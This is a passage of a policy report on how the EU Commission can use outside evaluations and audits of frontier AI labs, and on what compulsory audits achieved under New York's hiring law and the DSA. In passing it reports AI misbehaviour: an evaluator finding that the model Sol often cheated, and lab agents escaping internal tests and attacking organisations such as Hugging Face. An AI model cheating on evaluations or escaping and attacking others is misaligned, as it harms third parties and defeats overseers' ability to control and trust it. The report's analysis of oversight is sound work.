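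A panel member can use a published outside evaluation to propose an alert. But all members have signed declarations of confidentiality, and many also have duties to their employers. A member who saw something worrying under a lab's non-disclosure agreement might be unable to mention it.

### What a lab's own report is worth to the Commission

A report that a lab commissioned can reach the Commission in several ways, most regularly through the Code. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model when they release it, and must include any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the signatory must explain which exception applied. The signatory must also respect the evaluators' control over the publication of their findings.

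The Commission can also request the report under Article 91. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is due to receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and the Commission could ask OpenAI for that version. If OpenAI sent the redacted version instead, it would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

But Article 91 covers only providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make evaluators such as METR or Apollo hand over their notes. In a competition case, it can demand information from any company. Evaluators could volunteer their notes, as far as their agreements with the lab allow, but the Commission's regulation treats voluntary submission as consent, so the Commission may then give the accused lab access to the notes. Evaluators who hope the lab will invite them back might hesitate to submit them.

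Finally, the lab can send the report itself as evidence when it answers the preliminary findings.

The Act gives such a report no fixed weight, and a clean one creates no presumption that the lab complied. The Commission and the EU courts have no equivalent of California's hearsay rule that would exclude such reports. EU judges assess evidence freely and mainly consider how reliable it is, based on who wrote it, in what circumstances and for whom. In competition cases, they tend to trust a company's statements more when those statements harm its interests.

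By the same reasoning, METR's finding that Sol often cheated should carry more weight than a reassuring conclusion reached on the same terms. For the invented lab, a favourable outside test of single requests would support the 97% figure but would not answer the charge that nobody had tested long conversations. It might reduce the fine by showing that the lab had sought an independent opinion.

### How early reports could define an adequate evaluation

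Article 55 refers to the state of the art, and the Code repeatedly calls for "adequate" access, time and expertise. Neither term has a fixed meaning yet. The first reports could help define them, because the Commission can judge what is feasible from what labs have already done.

Virkkunen said in the autumn that the models had become harder to evaluate and that evaluating them required expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore sent the labs guidelines on how to run an external evaluation along with its questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as saying that the safety questions went to about ten companies. This lets the Commission compare their answers.

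Suppose seven of the ten providers gave outside evaluators four weeks with a version of the model without safeguards, two gave them ten days of API access, and one used no outside evaluators. The Commission would hardly need a technical standard to ask the last three to justify their approach. The two would probably offer four weeks at their next release, and the majority's practice would become the norm without a new law.

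The same process could establish a low standard. If all ten companies gave evaluators ten days and the Commission accepted this, a company that offered ten days in 2028 would say that it had followed accepted practice. The Commission could still demand more, since a company can rarely claim a right to leniency that others received, but the Commission's lawyers would have to explain why ten days had been adequate before. The Code's figure of 20 business days gives the Commission a good reason not to accept less without an explanation.

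The evaluators will also influence the norm. If METR and Apollo publish what access they asked for and what a lab refused, as Apollo and Transluce plan to do at OpenAI, the Commission can see where labs grant less access than experts think they need. It could also draw questions about conflicts of interest and limits on publication from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

A disadvantage is that most of this will happen in private. The Code does not require companies to publish their full model reports, so a small lab may not know what the Commission has accepted from a large one. The Commission could publish its guidelines and anonymized examples of good and bad evaluations. That would also help American auditors, who will have to decide what "best practices" means under Illinois law.

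One clear advantage of the EU approach over the Illinois audit is that the Commission can judge whether a company's promises are adequate, even if the company has not signed the Code. The invented lab's rival, which promised only that it "may" consult outside experts, would satisfy an Illinois auditor, but the Commission could find that promise inadequate.

In an open letter to the heads of EU governments in November, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, because comparing reports is of limited use if nobody has checked their accuracy (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

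### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday and is probably too late.

One group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another, sent to about 20 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mondaq describes all the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. The title may therefore give a lab an argument for not replying, but the argument does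 not look strong, because Article 91 requires providers to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control and models that are becoming harder to monitor.

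On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An outside evaluator might find incidents that the companies have not noticed and so cannot report.

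The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So by 4 December it had not announced an evaluation, a measure or a fine.

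A case over the summer's attacks would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The agents were in internal tests, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the attack. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this approach because it covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run.

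The argument is stronger for Sol than for the unreleased model. If OpenAI never sells that model in the EU, it may never become the model's "provider" there, and the Commission might have no right to test it. If OpenAI does sell it, the Commission can ask what the company learned from the attack and how it responded before release. Outside reports could be especially valuable then, because the Commission could compare Wijk and colleagues' record of how the model behaved in July with the risk assessment that OpenAI files.

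Proceedings are unlikely to be quick. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Formal proceedings over AI agents may also annoy the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

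## What compulsory audits have achieved in New York hiring and on EU platforms

No law has yet required a frontier developer to have its AI models audited, and the one in Illinois will not do so until 2028. Two older laws require yearly audits in other fields. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required audits of the largest online platforms since August of that year. Companies must publish the results under both laws, so researchers have been able to check who complied, what the auditors found and how regulators responded.

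### The New York City bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using certain software to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

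The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the rate at which the software advances its members by the rate for the group advanced most often. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 400 women, and advances 150 of the men (30%) and 108 of the women (27%). The women's impact ratio is 27 divided by 30, or 0.9, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

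Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example would fall below 0.8 if the tool advanced fewer than 96 of them. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men complies with this law by publishing the figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

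When a tool gives applicants a score and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women do, so the women's rate is 0.92 times the men's. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, women are interviewed at 0.43 times the men's rate, but the published audit would show only the 0.92.

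### Employers decide whether the law applies

A tool needs an audit only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

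For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, as a job applicant would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. They may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the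 rate could differ for warehouses or restaurants.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, while the penalty for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 is at most $547,500 a year. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. This could be because employers withhold bad results or because most of the tools treat groups similarly. The auditors interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

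The risk of a federal case has shrunk since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. The remaining legal risk comes mainly from private lawsuits and the states.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance. If a tool advances 30% of all applicants, one would expect six people from a group of 20 to advance. If only four do, the ratio is 0.67, although the tool may be fair.

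Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some people. Suppose another 100 applicants in the first example had not stated their sex, and all were women. If the tool advanced none of them, the women's rate would be 108 out of 500 and their ratio 0.72. If it advanced all 100, the ratio would be 1.39. Women could therefore have been at a clear disadvantage or a clear advantage despite the published ratio of 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme, and the share would fall to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

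Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In some cases they generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats people. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure.

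The auditor divides by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was, usually because the auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. The rules also leave much larger questions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor largely decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who do this work, list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the challenges in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, though their company sells software for these audits.

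### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

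The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. To test the complaints system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

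A system that relies on complaints was unlikely to work well, because few applicants know that software has ranked them. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action under New York's hiring law.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though DCI would gain from that because it carries out many of the audits the law requires. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In late August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as the notable development under Local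 Law 144. It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone.

### How the platform audits work

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets all of its duties under the Act, from handling users' complaints to assessing the service's risks to society. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same subjects in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

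The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use, and grades compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion uses the same three grades and is negative if any duty is graded negative.

If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company has one month to write a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe what it will do instead. The Commission and the national regulator receive both reports in full, while the company may remove confidential information from the public version. The Illinois attorney general, by contrast, will receive only the redacted report.

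A negative audit opinion does not establish that the company broke the law or automatically lead to a fine. The Commission's regulation on the audits, in the copy published by Lexaris, says that their findings "can meaningfully inform" supervision.

### What the first two rounds found

Companies published the first audit reports in November and December 2024. Auditors had assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Eighteen of the 19 received adverse or qualified opinions, according to *From regulation to reality*, a Compact article by staff of the audit firm KPMG.

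A negative audit opinion under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is less serious than it sounds, because a single failure is enough to produce one. The risk grows with the number of duties. A service with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 178 duties would meet them all only about one time in six. Still, unlike the New York auditor that never recorded a failure, the DSA auditors did give bad grades to companies that were paying them. One reason may be that a bad grade under the DSA has few consequences for the client.

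The second round of audits covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Content moderation duties received the most negative grades.

Critics doubt how much the grades mean. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms set some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, so a platform can pass by setting itself a generous deadline, just as an Illinois lab can pass with a vague framework. Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors checked the platforms' claims about transparency.

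### Audits and the Commission's fines

By the end of August 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA totaling €870 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

| Service | Case opened | Fine | Main failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading "verified" badges; poor archive of advertisements; obstacles for researchers |
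| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the risk from illegal products |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |

The first audit reports came out in November 2024, after the Commission had opened all three cases, so an audit report cannot have triggered any of the fines.

It is hard to tell whether an audit supported the Commission's decision against X. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, so an audit could at most have strengthened a case the Commission had already built. X (2025) later published an audit report covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, which the Commission could have read before its decision. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Commission relied on X's internal documents and on evidence from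 European civil society groups. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a calculation in the decision that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified badge. An auditor with access to the same records could have made that calculation.

Fabbri also notes that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay secret. The X decision became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Outsiders will usually be unable to tell whether an audit influenced a case.

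The evidence against Temu came from outside the audit system. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that an independent testing organisation bought products for the Commission and found that a very high percentage of the phone chargers it tested failed basic safety standards. Customs data and a complaint from the consumer organisation BEUC also contributed. The fine concerned Temu's first risk assessment, from 2024. Temu had only just come under the strictest rules and had not yet been audited.

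The Commission's more recent steps overlap with the auditors' criticisms. On 30 November 2026, it accepted commitments from Meta to make the complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram easier to use, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Complaints handling is close to the content moderation duties on which auditors gave the most negative grades. But the Commission had opened its case against Meta in April 2024, so the audits did not start this case either. The Commission also preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act in November 2026, according to a European Commission post (2026).

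In X's case, the audit follows enforcement. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that the decision to fine X requires it to submit plans that include audits, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access. An auditor checking whether X has carried out a specific plan has much clearer criteria than one grading every duty in the Act.

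### ChatGPT's first compulsory audit

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include the yearly audit.

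Google and Meta already undergo these audits for their search and social media services, but ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot subject to the rules. The first platforms had to publish their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first report would be due around April 2028, possibly before any report under the Illinois act.

The audit will probably leave out much of what OpenAI does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write code without searching the web might not be covered. However, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate the functions behind it and related systems where applicable, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies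 ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).

Audits under the DSA overlap only partly with frontier safety. OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security, among other things. On public security, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI had considered that ChatGPT might help someone find instructions for a weapon. The audit would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, because the DSA regulates services offered to the public. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose AI models.

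### Why so little enforcement has followed

Defenders of both laws can argue that audits are meant to change what companies do, which the number of fines doesn't measure. Wright and colleagues, though critical of the New York law, think it makes some employers measure their results and consider whether they need the software. One employer told them it no longer used such tools for jobs in the city. Dropping the tools may not help applicants, because the law does not require anyone to measure the bias of the human recruiters who take over.

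The same argument is stronger for the DSA, because companies have to respond to each recommendation. If an auditor finds that a complaint form does not work and the platform repairs it, the Commission has no reason to open a case, so the success does not appear in the statistics. But there would also be no case if the platform ignored the auditor and the Commission did nothing. Comparing a platform's grades for the same duty over several years would help to distinguish these two situations, provided that the benchmarks stayed the same.

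Another explanation is that cases take a long time. The three companies were fined between 19 and 28 months after their cases opened. If the Commission had opened a case in early 2025 because of an audit report, a fine might not come until 2027. So it is too early to conclude that platform audits never lead to fines.

This excuse does not work for New York, where the department needed only to read short tables that employers had already published. The law's design is a better explanation. It lets employers decide whether they are covered, sets no pass mark and gives them a reason to hide bad results. The department also did not use the expertise available to it.

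Stricter design can improve compulsory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories' auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a common fund, and had their readings spot-checked by the researchers. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and these factories polluted less.

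### What carries over to frontier models

Illinois's frontier AI rules mostly avoid the problem of New York employers exempting themselves from audits. Illinois bases its audit requirement on training operations and revenue, and so few companies are near the thresholds that officials would probably notice a missing audit. Illinois also requires developers to send the redacted report to the state, so nobody will have to search hundreds of websites for it. In New York, some companies posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

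Frontier developers also have an incentive to hide bad news. A developer that fears a lawsuit like California's might rather pay a penalty of up to $1 million than publish an audit report that its opponents could quote. Without much higher penalties, the state would have to rely on the bad publicity from a missing report.

Benchmarks set by the audited company are probably a bigger problem for labs than for platforms. The DSA contains some duties that an auditor can check fairly easily, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. Hiring software makes thousands of similar decisions, from which an auditor can calculate a rate. Frontier auditors will have to judge whether a lab has prepared for catastrophes that have never happened. Auditors in New York could not agree on which group to divide by, and frontier auditors will probably disagree much more about what counts as an adequate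 test.

The Comptroller's findings also suggest a risk for Illinois, where the attorney general's office could easily accept a weak audit if it lacks technical staff. The city's reviewers missed most of the problems in simple tables of ratios, and a report on a lab's biological safeguards is much harder to evaluate. The Commission is better prepared because it can appoint experts and test a model itself.

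Audits could be more useful for frontier AI than they have been for platforms, because outsiders can check less for themselves. The Commission did not need Temu's auditor, because anyone can order a phone charger and test it, and the students in New York could search employers' websites. But outsiders cannot get access to an unreleased model or watch a lab's agents at work. To investigate these, an enforcer has few sources besides the lab's own records, its staff, and any auditor or inspector who has been allowed inside.
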